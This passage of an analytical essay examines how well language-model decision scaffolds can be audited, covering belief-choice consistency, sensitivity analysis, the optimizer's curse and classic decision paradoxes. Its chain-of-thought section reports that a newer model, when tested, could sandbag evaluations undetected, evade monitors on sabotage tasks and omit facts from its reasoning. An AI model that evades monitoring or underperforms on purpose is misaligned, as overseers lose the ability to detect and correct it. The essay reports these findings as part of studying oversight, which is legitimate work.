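Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) report the least favourable results, in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. They asked seven models, the strongest being Gemini 2.5 Pro, how likely future events were. They then told each model the market's probability, gave it an imaginary $100 and instructed it to bet in line with its beliefs. No model bet on the side favoured by its stated belief in more than 79% of cases, and the GPT models bet against their stated beliefs more often than not.

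GPT-4o and both Gemini models could handle a simpler version, correctly betting everything on heads when the market probability of heads was 25% for a fair coin. But this test can't detect the likely mistake of backing the likelier outcome whatever the market probability, because neither side of a fair coin is likelier. If a model's estimate for an event is 60% and the market probability is 75%, a model making this mistake would bet on the event when it should bet against it.

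Seeing the market's figure could also have changed the models' beliefs. That would explain smaller bets, but not bets on the wrong side. If a model's estimate moves from 60% part of the way to the market's 75%, it is still below the market's figure, so the model should still bet against the event.

Other experiments by Pal and colleagues found moderate agreement between models' confidence and their behavior. Models could use a search tool that was guaranteed to return the right answer to a trivia question, and most used it somewhat more often when their confidence was low. When a user challenged an answer, models also tended to defend it more firmly if they were confident in it. For some combinations of model and confidence measure, however, there was almost no relationship between confidence and search use.

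The contract experiment in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* found much closer agreement between stated probabilities and choices. Each model received nine offers of coding work, one at a time, and earned $1 for correct code or lost $1 for incorrect code. All the models overestimated their chances of success, but for each level of earnings so far, a single cut-off on the stated probability reproduced nearly all of a model's decisions to accept or decline.

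Two features of the method limit what this result shows. The researchers fitted the cut-offs to the same decisions they used to measure the agreement. The models also gave the probability and the decision in one reply, with the probability first, so they could base one on the other. Pal et al. and Yamin et al. had asked for the two separately.

The contracts are also a realistic example of how computing the choice could hurt. After a few contracts, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of the offers, which was the ideal rate, and its profits rose. Its stated chances of success fell much less and remained too high. A calculation to maximise profit would accept every contract with a stated chance above 50%, so it would probably have accepted too many. The researchers attribute the model's caution to risk aversion, but the model could also have been allowing for its own overconfidence.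 The decisions alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes the reverse problem. It studies models that can decline to answer to avoid a penalty for mistakes. Their stated confidence was informative, but they kept answering even when the penalty was high. They lost much more than they would have under the best rule for declining based on that confidence, so applying such a rule outside the model would have helped.

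### Where the studies clash

Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers asked. Agreement between the stated probability and the choice was high when the model could see the probability as it chose, as in the contracts and in GPT-5.5's two-step conversations. It was usually lower when the probability and the choice came from separate conversations. A model that bases its choice on a number it has just written may be doing what the user wants, but that doesn't show that the same number would have guided its choice if nobody had asked for it.

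The studies conflict more directly on whether better models are more consistent. Smolin and Wilder found that the predictability of a model's answers rose with its general capability. Pal and colleagues found that consistency correlated only moderately with performance on the task (0.51 on average) and weakly with calibration (0.17), and Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models. Correlations across at most seven models are imprecise, and all seven are now old. Reasoning effort may matter as much as the choice of model, since GPT-5.5 contradicted its own number in 13% of separate decisions without reasoning and in fewer than 2% with it.

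It is difficult to infer a model's beliefs from its choices, without using its stated probabilities, when its utilities are also unknown. In the simulations in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026), a realistic number of choices was enough to estimate how closely a decision-maker followed expected utility, but not to separate beliefs from utilities. Adding choices between gambles with known probabilities narrowed the uncertainty about the utilities by less than 1%.

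Checking whether a model's stated beliefs explain its choices is much easier when the auditor sets the utilities, because they determine the threshold probability of infection above which the model should order tests. If the model orders tests when the threshold is 20% or 30% but not when it is 40%, it is acting as if the chance of infection were between 30% and 40%. A stated probability of 70% would then explain those decisions poorly.

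## What can a person check in the record, and what does that cost?

Suppose the farmer keeps the record of her original decision between avocados and pears, and wants to check it before she plants. The record contains the 30% chance of drought, the four harvests, the scores of 76 and 67, and every prompt and reply.

### Replaying and tracing

She can start by entering the numbers in a spreadsheet, checking that they give 76 and 67, and confirming that the scaffold chose the option with the higher score. This basic check would have caught the DecisionFlow run that chose an option scoring 1.17 over one scoring 1.26. The DecisionFlow calculation for the paramedic contains only eight weights and scores, so anyone can redo it by hand, but redoing a DeLLMa run requires software.

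To find a wrong input, she has to trace each number to the prompt and reply that produced it, because replaying can't reveal the error. Tracing supports the second sense of auditing, contesting the inputs. One of the DecisionFlow errors that Chen and colleagues list shows how useful this can be. The farm report forecast apple production 3% higher than in the previous season and 5% lower than in the season before that. From this the model produced a bell curve for the effect on apple yield, centred on −2% with a spread of 1%. The −2% looks like the sum of the two percentages, which is meaningless because they are relative to different years. Nothing in the quoted forecast supports the 1% either. If the 1% is a standard deviation, the curve implies only about a 2% chance of a positive effect.

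A person can also catch misreadings by tracing. He and colleagues had three annotators mark whether the factors in 150 cases were present, absent or undetermined. The largest Qwen model gave the right mark 86.3% of the time. If its errors are independent, a record with seven factors will contain at least one misreading about 64% of the time, though some misreadings won't affect the result. A person can find misreadings by comparing the marks with the text, which is easier than judging a probability.

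The record often contains no reason for a probability. DeLLMa's forecasting prompt calls for a phrase for each value but no explanation, so the only support for "continued drought: very likely" is the model's reply. The prompt also includes a sample answer to show the format, in which heavy precipitation is "very likely" and drought only "somewhat likely". The farmer can suspect that this sample influenced the ratings, but she can't check that from the record. If she asks the model for its reasons later, she will get new text that may have nothing to do with the original rating.

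### Finding the inputs that matter

A person can decide which inputs to check most carefully by using a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how far each input would have to move, with the others fixed, before the choice changed.

| Input | Recorded value | Pears win if it is | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of drought | 30% | above 43% | 13 points |
| Avocado harvest, normal year | 100 | below 87 | −13% |
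| Avocado harvest, drought | 20 | below −10 | Impossible |
| Pear harvest, normal year | 70 | above 83 | +18% |
| Pear harvest, drought | 60 | above 90 | +50% |

She should therefore check the forecast and the two harvests for a normal year. She can ignore the avocado harvest in a drought.

Changing one input at a time can miss combinations of changes that reverse the choice. If the chance of drought is 36% and avocados yield 92 in a normal year, each number is well within its own margin, but together they put pears ahead, 66.4 to 66.1.

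The analysis is harder for DeLLMa, because changing a rating changes which states the code draws, and the model would have to rank the new ones. One can approximate the result by keeping the old states and rankings and weighting each state by its new probability divided by its old one. In the small DeLLMa example, three of the four sampled states had normal weather and one had a drought, which the model rated "unlikely" (25%). Changing that rating to "likely" would raise the chance of drought to 45%, giving the drought state a weight of about 1.8 and the others about 0.73. Avocados would still win, with a score of 0.02 against −0.14, and the choice would change only if the chance of drought exceeded 54%. This threshold is very rough because the sample contains only one drought. The ranking prompt also repeats the ratings, so a new run could produce different rankings.

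Sensitivity analysis can be falsely reassuring when the model has invented a plausible probability. Suppose the correct chance of drought is 50%, so the farmer should plant pears, but the model estimated 30%. A person can reproduce the arithmetic behind that estimate, but the record has no source for it beyond the model's reply. The estimate would have to rise 13 points to change the choice. If the model had invented 10% instead, the margin would be 33 points, and the wrong choice would look even safer. The table also has no row for water rationing, because nobody included it in the calculation.

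### Waiting for the outcome

An auditor can expose invented probabilities by comparing forecasts with events, but only if there are many forecasts. If droughts follow 43% of the forecasts that put the chance at 30%, an auditor needs about 100 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of noticing the error. One farm makes one such forecast a year. Pooling forecasts from many farms in the same state would not help much, because the same drought affects them all.

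A single wrong forecast proves little, but it can help an auditor find something the model left out. In an example that He and colleagues classify as a failure, all four factors favoured a rise in a share price, IDEA gave an 81% probability of a rise, and the price fell. The model had checked its factors for gaps, but it had no access to the options market, where traders expected a fall.

Some forecasts can't be checked against outcomes. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it can't easily discover that it refused good applicants. Outcomes can't confirm the utilities at all.

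None of these checks tests faithfulness, the most demanding sense of "auditable". Testing it would require separate conversations in which the model itself chooses a crop under several sets of harvests.

### Changing a weight or giving an instruction

In IDEA's loan example, setting the weight on credit history to zero moved the probability of approval from 21.6% to 52.3%. IDEA also compares such edits with written instructions, using 100 cases from each of three data sets on common sense, planning and time. The researchers switched one factor between its favourable and unfavourable values, kept the others fixed and measured the change in probability. They then repeated this after telling the model to ignore the factor. The table shows how much of the factor's effect each method removed.

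| Model | Instruction, chain of thought | Instruction, stated probability | Instruction, probability of the answer word | IDEA edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 12% | 33% | 27% | 100% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 36% | 8% | 43% | 100% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 18% | 41% | 6% | 100% |

In another test, one factor was supposed to have between one and five times the effect of another. Instructing the model produced ratios that missed the target by 63% to 95% on average, while editing the formula produced the exact ratio.

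IDEA's perfect scores follow from the arithmetic, since a factor with no weight can't affect the total. Instructions never removed even half of a factor's effect, which is the informative result. The models are fairly small, and stronger ones may follow such instructions better. The comparison also leaves out the obvious alternative of deleting the credit history before the model reads the application.

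Removing a factor exactly can still have unwanted effects. IDEA's formula counts a favourable factor as 1 and an unfavourable one as 0, so after the edit everyone gets the score of a person with the unfavourable value. In another of the credit examples, a good history has a weight of 1.43, which multiplies the odds of approval by about 4.2. Leaving aside the extra weights for pairs, an applicant with a good history and a 70% chance of approval would drop to about 36%, while one with a poor history would stay where she was. To keep its overall approval rate the same, the bank would also have to raise the formula's starting value. (The loan illustration must treat credit history differently, because there the same edit raises the probability.)

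Credit history could also affect the decision through other factors. The test held those factors fixed, but in practice the model reads the whole application when it marks them, so a missed payment could still lead it to mark the applicant's finances as unstable.

### Reading the chain of thought instead

A chain of thought is usually much shorter than a DeLLMa record and needs no special training to read. But a reader can't tell which sentences affected the answer, and in the experiments by Cox and colleagues, a probe could often predict the answer before the reasoning began. The farmer can delete a sentence about drought and have the model continue from the edited text, but it may give the same answer for a different reason.

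The reasoning also does not necessarily become more revealing as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, reports that the model's monitorability is lower than its predecessor's, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect a model's behaviour, especially misbehaviour, from its chain of thought. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. The model card calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, and the drop holds for most lengths of output.

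These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions, and that it found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. The tests therefore show that Astra's reasoning can omit something important, but not that Astra would misreport its reasons for preferring avocados. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

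The problem could get worse. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which run text through the same network layers repeatedly, so more of the computation can happen without appearing in words. The safety experts Fortune interviewed were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody can read a model's reasoning steps.

A scaffold only partly avoids this problem. Its choice follows from the written numbers, whatever the model's reasoning was, but a model that can leave a fact out of its reasoning can also give a probability that ignores it. Reporting a 44% chance of drought would be enough to make the calculation select pears.

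Chains of thought still have uses. According to Gizmodo, a 2025 paper co-written by OpenAI researchers describes them as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, and OpenAI says such monitoring has helped it reduce misaligned behaviour. They can also reveal gaps in a scaffold's record that no replay would reveal. For example, the farmer might see that the model's reasoning mentions water rationing but the list of states does not.

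### Do people catch the mistakes?

Liu and colleagues base their claim of auditability on a decision tree from a DeLLMa run, which they say can promote transparency and trust. The printed tree shows only two fruits with two sampled states each, about 3% of the 128 state-action pairs that even a two-fruit choice normally involves. They report no test of the tree with users, so they do not establish that it helps anyone spot a bad recommendation.

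More trust in a scaffold can make decisions worse. Suppose a scaffold chooses between two options and is right 70% of the time. Without a tree, users accept 80% of its right recommendations and 50% of its wrong ones. With a tree, they accept 90% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. They accept far more of its advice, but their share of right choices falls from 71% to 69%. A useful study would have to measure how often people reject wrong recommendations, as well as how much they like the explanation.

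An experiment by He and colleagues comes closer to this. Three experts in each subject first ranked IDEA's factors by importance without seeing the weights. Their combined ranking generally matched IDEA's, with an average correlation of 0.83, ranging from 0.71 on share prices to 0.94 on common sense. Experts then examined 100 cases that IDEA had got wrong. They removed factors they considered irrelevant and added missing ones, which corrected 38 of the answers. Giving the same feedback in words to a model using a chain of thought corrected 12.

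This suggests that experts can correct a formula more easily than they can steer a model with words. It doesn't show that they can tell which answers need correcting, because the test used only cases that IDEA had got wrong. With the largest Qwen model, IDEA was right 78.6% of the time across the five data sets, so correcting 38% of its mistakes would raise accuracy by about 8 percentage points. If the experts also made one in ten of the right answers wrong, nearly all of that gain would disappear.

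Chen and colleagues gave annotators 40 medical, 20 farming and 20 share-price cases and asked whether each step of DecisionFlow had captured the information accurately or made the correct decision. The annotators rated the scoring and filtering step the least accurate. It gave attributes the wrong values and discarded too much, and it also largely determines the choice.

Other steps can fail in ways a reader could notice. In one case, the instruction was to prioritize patients already under care. One patient was ready for complex surgery and the other had just arrived, but the attribute table omitted whether each was already receiving treatment, so the method could not apply the instruction. Someone comparing the table with the description could see the omission, but the study does not show whether a busy doctor would.

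### Accuracy against legibility

Keeping the record short enough for a person to read may make the choices worse. DeLLMa's accuracy on the fruit problems was 60.0% with 16 sampled states per fruit and 73.3% with 64. For a problem with four fruits, going from 16 to 64 raises the number of model calls from 3 to 10 and the prompt text from 5,181 to 20,639 tokens (words or parts of words). The longer text is about 15,000 English words, or an hour's reading for one decision. The size of the accuracy gain is uncertain because all the fruit problems depend on one ranking.

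A larger sample makes each mistake less important. With four states, a misjudged one makes up a quarter of a fruit's average, while with 64 it makes up less than 2%, so the farmer has less reason to read every ranking. She still needs to look for mistakes that recur throughout the record, such as counting high lemon prices in favour of pears.

IDEA's formula is short enough to read, but much of its length comes from the extra weights for pairs of factors, and seven factors have 21 possible pairs. Removing the pair weights lowered the largest model's accuracy on share prices from 69.3% to 51.7%, barely better than guessing, but lowered its accuracy on common-sense questions only from 95.1% to 92.4%. He et al. also tried a stronger penalty on pair weights with the 8-billion-parameter model. On the common-sense questions, this raised the share of pair weights that were zero from 46% to 88% and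 reduced accuracy by just over one percentage point. How much accuracy a simpler formula loses therefore depends on how strongly the factors interact in the problem.

Shortening the list of factors also lowered accuracy on the credit questions, from 68.9% to 64.8% when 30% of the factors were removed and to 54.1% when half were. The researchers apparently removed the factors with the largest weights first, so removing minor ones should reduce accuracy less.

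In one test, however, the readable formula was nearly as accurate as a more complex method. When He and colleagues replaced the formula with a small neural network, whose weights don't have the same clear meaning, accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average, which could be chance.

Producing the record also takes time. For six factors, IDEA needs about 84 calls to set up and 56 more for each case. With the 8-billion-parameter model, a case took 18.4 seconds when the calls ran one after another and about 5 seconds when they ran in parallel. A direct question took 0.8 seconds.

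Even an accurate, readable record can lead to a worse choice if its numbers leave out information that the model had. For instance, choices computed from Gemini 3.5 Flash's probabilities were worse than its own choices.

### Summaries and spot checks

A summary can save the farmer from reading everything. For her original decision, code could show that normal years add 21 points to the avocados' lead (0.7 × 30) and droughts subtract 12 (0.3 × 40), leaving 9. For a full DeLLMa run, it could list the few sampled states that most favour the winning fruit and the few that count most against it. She would learn more from this list than from a tree with any two states. Code is safer than a language model here because a model's summary can introduce new mistakes, as GPT-4's explanation did when it got the direction of the avocado yield wrong.

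Spot checks work best for common errors. If 3 of the 48 ratings in a seven-fruit run are wrong, checking 20 at random has an 81% chance of finding at least one. If only one is wrong, the chance is 42%, even though that error may determine the choice. It makes sense to check the inputs with the smallest margins first, then a random sample of the others, because an invented number can have a large margin.

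He and colleagues looked through the factors from 300 cases for signs of bias and found none. If the cases were a random sample, this result is still compatible with bias in up to about 1% of cases, which could affect many people at a large bank. They acknowledge that the check was limited and recommend a separate fairness review before anyone uses the method for consequential decisions. A factor that sounds neutral, such as how long someone has lived at the same address, can put some groups at a disadvantage.

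A scaffold could also ask the model directly for its choice and send the case to a person whenever that choice differs from the computed one. This adds only one model call and would flag some cases where the calculation has discarded something useful. The reviewer would still have to work out which choice was better. If the model relied on the same invented chance of drought both times, the two choices would agree and nobody would review the case.

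## What can the expected-utility formula leave out or exaggerate?

Even if every probability is accurate and every utility is the farmer's own, the formula ranks only the listed actions, using only the listed states. Checking the arithmetic will not show that the best option is missing.

DeLLMa's farmer, for example, has to plant all ten acres with one fruit. The cautious farmer from the first section prefers pears, with an expected utility of 0.77, to avocados, with 0.70. If she planted half the land with each, she would harvest 85 in a normal year and 40 in a drought. Suppose she gives these harvests utilities of 0.93 and 0.45. The mixed planting has an expected utility of 0.7 × 0.93 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.786, which is higher than that of either fruit alone.

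*Assessing the Quality of Large Language Models and Human Inputs to a Decision* (Abbas, Hupman and Monger, 2026) proposes a framework for assessing what models and people each contribute to a decision, and includes two benchmark case studies. In *LAMDA*, the model drafts the elements of the influence diagram, so it proposes what the calculation will consider. A person reviewing such a draft will notice a missing option or state only if she questions the draft.

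A randomised trial gives some reason to doubt that reviewers do this. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists analyse a data set with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy. At four points in the analysis, a coin toss decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in justifying their choices, and only 15% mentioned the agent. The agent's influence on the final recommendation was smaller, about 17 percentage points, and could be due to chance. The trial tested choices of method, not lists of options, but reviewers who accept a model's method so readily may well accept its list of states too.

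### Small worlds

Savage recognised the problem in the 1954 book that contains his theorem. Nobody can consider every way the future might turn out, so people reason about a "small world", a simplified description that groups many detailed states together. An outcome in the small world is a gamble in the larger one. For example, the table entry "Avocados in a normal year: 100" gives a single value, but the harvest in a normal year still depends on details the table omits.

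Suppose water rationing has a 25% chance in a normal year and would cut the avocado harvest from 100 to 40, without affecting pears or drought years. The entry in the table should then be 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 40 = 85. With that entry, avocados score 65.5 and pears win with 67. The table doesn't need a separate row for rationing if the 85 already accounts for it. A small world works when every entry is the correct average over the details it leaves out, but a checker can't tell from the entry whether anyone took that average.

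Probabilities can also depend on how finely the possible events are divided. In DeLLMa, if normal weather is "very likely" (6) and drought "unlikely" (2), drought has a probability of 25%. If the list has mild, moderate and severe drought instead, the model can reasonably call each one "unlikely", since each is part of an unlikely event. The three ratings add up to 6, and the probability of some kind of drought becomes 6 out of 12, or 50%. If all three kinds of drought led to the harvests in the farmer's original table, she would switch to pears because drought is listed as three events instead of one.

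### Why the winning score is usually too high

The formula also exaggerates the value of the highest-scoring action, which often ranks first partly because of an error in its favour. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this bias in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

Suppose each option i has a true expected utility μ_i, and the scaffold's estimate is

V_i = μ_i + e_i

where the errors e_i average zero. With two equally good options, the winner's score is too high by the larger of the two errors. The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the distance between them. The average of the errors is zero in the long run, so the expected excess is half the expected distance. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, their difference has a standard deviation of √2, and its average size is √2 × √(2/π), or about 1.13. Half of that is 0.56.

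The excess in the winning option's score grows with the number of options, because a longer list gives more chances for a large favourable error. It averages 0.85 standard deviations of the error for three equally good options and 1.35 for seven. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives about 2 for thirty. If seven fruits were all worth 70 and the scaffold's errors had a standard deviation of 10, the winning fruit would score about 83.5 on average.

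The bias doesn't depend on the options being equal. Let w be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then V_w is at least V_b, and μ_w is at most μ_b, so

V_w − μ_w ≥ V_b − μ_b.

The right-hand side averages zero because each estimate is correct on average. The left-hand side, which is the excess in the winner's score, must therefore average zero or more.

When the options' true values are far apart, errors rarely change which option ranks first, and the bias shrinks. The table gives the results for three options with equally spaced true values and errors of standard deviation 1.

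| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average excess in the winner's score | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. Their original paper gave an excess of only 0.22 for a gap of 1, because an error in their simulation made the bias look much smaller than it was.

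Choosing the highest-scoring option can still be reasonable despite the curse. The problem, as Andrew Gelman (2026) explains in *The optimizer's curse*, is believing its score afterwards. A farmer who picks avocados because they scored 76 may be choosing well, but she shouldn't borrow money on the assumption that the harvest will be worth 76. The winner's lead over the other options can also be exaggerated. The scores of two equally good options with errors of standard deviation 1 will differ by 1.13 on average, so the safety margins in a sensitivity analysis tend to look larger than they should.

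Errors that affect every option equally cause no such bias, since they don't change the ranking. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the excess for seven options falls from 1.35 to about 0.96. DeLLMa's shared states reduce the bias because an unusually wet sample raises the estimates for all the fruits that like rain. But a mistakenly favorable belief about avocados alone still raises their estimate relative to the other fruits.

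### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as uncertain evidence and combine it with a prior, an expectation formed before the analysis. If true values in similar decisions follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation τ, and a score has an error of standard deviation σ, Bayes' rule gives the adjusted score

m + (V − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Noisier scores move further towards m. Suppose crops on similar farms average 70, with a standard deviation of 10. The scaffold scores avocados at 90 on thin evidence, with an error of 20, and pears at 80 on good evidence, with an error of 5. The adjusted scores are 74 for avocados and 78 for pears, so the choice changes from avocados to pears. If both errors had been the same size, avocados would still have ranked first, with a more believable score.

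A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* shows how picking the highest estimate can go wrong when some estimates are less accurate than others. One box of coins is labeled 50, which is nearly exact. Nine other boxes have labels that are off by up to about 20 coins, and the highest of these labels is 60. All nine hold 45 coins, so the box labeled 60 is a worse choice than the one labeled 50.

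The remedy needs a prior, and other commenters there object that nobody says where it should come from. A company that has used a scaffold for hundreds of similar decisions can base a prior on how past scores compared with results, but a farmer making one choice has no such record. If the model invents a prior for the farmer, that number also needs checking.

### The value of asking or waiting

A table that offers only avocados and pears also hides the possibility of finding out more before planting. Perfect information about the weather would be worth

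Σ P(s) × [best U(s, a) in state s] − best EU(a).

At a 30% chance of drought, this gives the 12 units of harvest calculated earlier (88 − 76), so a perfect forecast is worth 12 units to the farmer and an imperfect one is worth less. The well-calibrated forecaster who says either 90% or 10% raises the farmer's average harvest to about 84, so that forecast is worth about 8.

The value of knowing about a drought in advance depends on how close the decision is. While avocados are the default, knowing saves her 40 units in a drought, so the information is worth 40p, where p is the chance of drought. Once pears are the default, it lets her gain 30 units in a normal year, so it is worth 30 × (1 − p). The value peaks at about 17 units when p is 43%, the point where the default switches. Information that couldn't change the choice, such as a more exact figure for avocados in a drought, is worth nothing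 to this decision.

A scaffold can therefore list "ask" or "wait" as an action and score it like any other. Suppose the farmer could wait until the weather was certain, but planting late would lower the utility of either crop by 10 units. Waiting would score 88 − 10 = 78 and beat planting avocados now. If planting late lowered utility by 15 units instead, she should plant now.

Deferring a medical decision works the same way. In the earlier infection example, where a false alarm costs 3, a miss costs 7 and the chance of infection is 40%, the best immediate choice has an expected cost of 1.8. Referring the patient to a specialist who is always right is worthwhile if the fee and any harm from delay total less than 1.8. A fixed penalty for deferring, as in the medical experiments, is a shortcut that omits what the specialist would learn.

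The optimizer's curse affects this calculation too. Gelman describes decision trees with many branches, in which the analyst picks the option with the best estimated payoff on each branch and then averages. Picking the highest estimate favours options whose payoffs were overestimated, so the average overstates the value of the whole tree. The calculation for perfect information picks the best option in every state, so noisy utilities can make asking or waiting look more valuable than it is. The calculation also omits the value of discovering a state that nobody listed. For example, the farmer might learn about water rationing while she waits, but the 12 units don't include the value of learning this.

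### When one decision leads to another

Many choices leave room to react later. Suppose that after planting avocados the farmer can see a drought coming and buy extra water for 30 units, which raises the harvest from 20 to 80. Avocados are then worth 50 in a drought, and their expected utility rises from 76 to 85. If extra water isn't worth buying for pears, the chance of drought above which pears are the better choice rises from 43% to 75%. A table that treats planting as the only decision gives the wrong threshold, even if all its numbers are right. The calculation has to start with the last decision, work out the best action in each situation, and use those values for the decision before it.

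*PlanU* (Deng, Deng and colleagues, 2025) argues that DeLLMa is unsuitable for tasks with several steps, because it forecasts hidden factors and chooses once, with no way to take account of what happens after each action. PlanU instead searches a tree of possible actions and outcomes. It stores a range of possible returns for each action, not only an average, and favours unfamiliar situations so that the search doesn't settle too early.

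They tested both methods on Blocksworld, in which an agent stacks coloured blocks in a given order. Each action had a 20% chance of failing and leaving the blocks as they were. The table shows success rates with Mistral-7B, a small model. The last row is the calculated maximum for a plan fixed in advance with no spare actions, which succeeds only if no action fails.

| Method | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps | 8 steps |
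|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 51% | 28% | 13% | 0% |
| DeLLMa | 60% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| PlanU | 100% | 80% | 56% | 22% |
| Fixed plan, at best | 64% | 41% | 26% | 17% |

PlanU beats the limit at every task length, which it can only do by reacting to failures. DeLLMa comes close to the limit at two steps but falls far below it on longer tasks, so the lack of feedback can't be the only cause of its low results. A small model may have written poor plans.

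The test also favors PlanU. Deng and colleagues gave DeLLMa each task as a single decision, which it was not designed for, while PlanU learned from repeated trials in the environment. A farmer deciding what to plant can't run such trials first. PlanU also did well with stronger models, reaching 39% on eight-step tasks with GPT-4.1, but Deng and colleagues did not report running DeLLMa on those models.

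They also report that DeLLMa and several other methods did poorly on a simpler test that involves no sequence. Stock A always earns 0.9, while stock B has a 60% chance of earning 1 and otherwise earns nothing. A has the higher expected value, 0.9 compared with 0.6. DeLLMa's use of rankings may explain its failure. A perfect ranking puts B's profit first, A's second and B's zero last. If the fitted scores are 1, 0 and −1, B averages 0.2 and A averages 0, so the code wrongly picks B.

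### Allais and attitudes to risk

The errors described so far come from the formula's inputs, but some critics reject the formula itself. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two pairs of gambles that many people rank in a way that fits no utility function. Savage presented such gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets, and the version here uses rounder prizes.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
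|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people prefer A to B because A is certain, but prefer D to C because the chances are similar and D's prize is much larger. But A and B differ only on the first eleven tickets, and on those tickets C matches A and D matches B. Under expected utility, anyone who prefers A to B must therefore also prefer C to D.

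In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak defends people who choose A and D. Her rule starts from an action's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², unlikely improvements count for less. With this weighting and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes, A scores 1 against B's 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.990, and D scores 0.020 against C's 0.012, so the rule selects A and D.

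It would also change the farmer's choice from avocados to pears. With the harvests as utilities, avocados score 20 + 0.7² × 80 = 59.2 and pears score 60 + 0.7² × 10 = 64.9. A curved utility function can also favour pears, but it does so by making extra harvest less valuable to her. Under Buchak's rule, she can value every unit equally and still care about how the good and bad results are spread.

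Savage replied that he had first chosen the equivalents of A and D himself, but when he laid the gambles out by ticket, he decided that choosing D had been an error. Other defenders of expected utility say that the table leaves out relevant parts of the outcomes. Winning nothing after refusing a certain million may be worse than winning nothing in a lottery one expected to lose. If so, the two "nothings" have different utilities and the choices are consistent. However, almost any choice becomes consistent if one may add enough feelings to the outcomes.

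Another objection concerns choices made in sequence. Suppose someone learns that her ticket is between 1 and 11 before she has to choose. She faces the same decision in both pairs, a certain million or a ten-in-eleven chance of five million. Whichever she takes, she departs from one of her original plans. Such a person may pay to avoid free information, which an expected-utility maximiser never has reason to do. Buchak answers that people can reasonably care about a plan as a whole, including outcomes that are no longer possible. A scaffold that used her rule would need to measure r for each user, and few users have thought about what their r is.

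### Ellsberg and unknown probabilities

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather win $100 for drawing a red ball than for drawing a black one, but would also rather win it for drawing "black or yellow" than for drawing "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is more probable than black and the second implies the reverse, so no single set of probabilities fits both. These people seem to dislike bets whose chances they don't know.

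The farmer may feel the same about a 30% chance of drought if a model gave that figure without a source. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a rule for such cases called maximin expected utility. It compares actions by their lowest expected utility across a set of plausible probabilities and selects the action for which this is highest.

| Plausible chance of drought | Avocados, lowest score | Pears, lowest score | Choice |
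|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | 68 | 66 | Avocados |
| 20% to 50% | 60 | 65 | Pears |

Expected-utility theorists object that the rule ignores everything except the worst case. If the farmer considers every figure between 20% and 50% equally plausible, her average is 35%, and avocados score higher, 72 to 66.5. Under the rule, adding one pessimistic forecast to the range can reverse the choice, however little she trusts that forecast. Howard Raiffa replied to Ellsberg that someone who may bet on either black or yellow can toss a coin to pick the colour. Her chance of winning is then one in three whatever the urn contains, the same as for red. That argument is persuasive for urns, but the farmer can't use a coin toss to remove her uncertainty about the weather.

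She can use the range without settling the dispute. If avocados have the highest expected utility at every plausible probability, both rules select them. If the range includes the switch point, the record should include this, because the choice then depends on a judgement that the single figure of 30% doesn't show. Asking the model repeatedly isn't enough to establish the range, since it may give the same baseless figure every time.

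### Constraints that no utility should outweigh

Some goals aren't meant to be traded off against others. A hospital might forbid treatment without consent, whatever the expected benefit. A large negative utility can't express this rule, because a large enough benefit will outweigh any finite penalty, and so will a small benefit if the violation is unlikely enough. The rule breaks von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition, which requires that for any three outcomes ranked from best to worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

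Large penalties also distort ordinary choices. Suppose the farmer assigns −10,000 to draining a neighbour's well, and growing avocados has a 0.1% chance of doing so. The score for avocados falls from 76 to about 66, one point below pears. If the chance were 0.05%, avocados would still score higher than pears. The choice depends on a tiny probability that the model is unlikely to estimate well.

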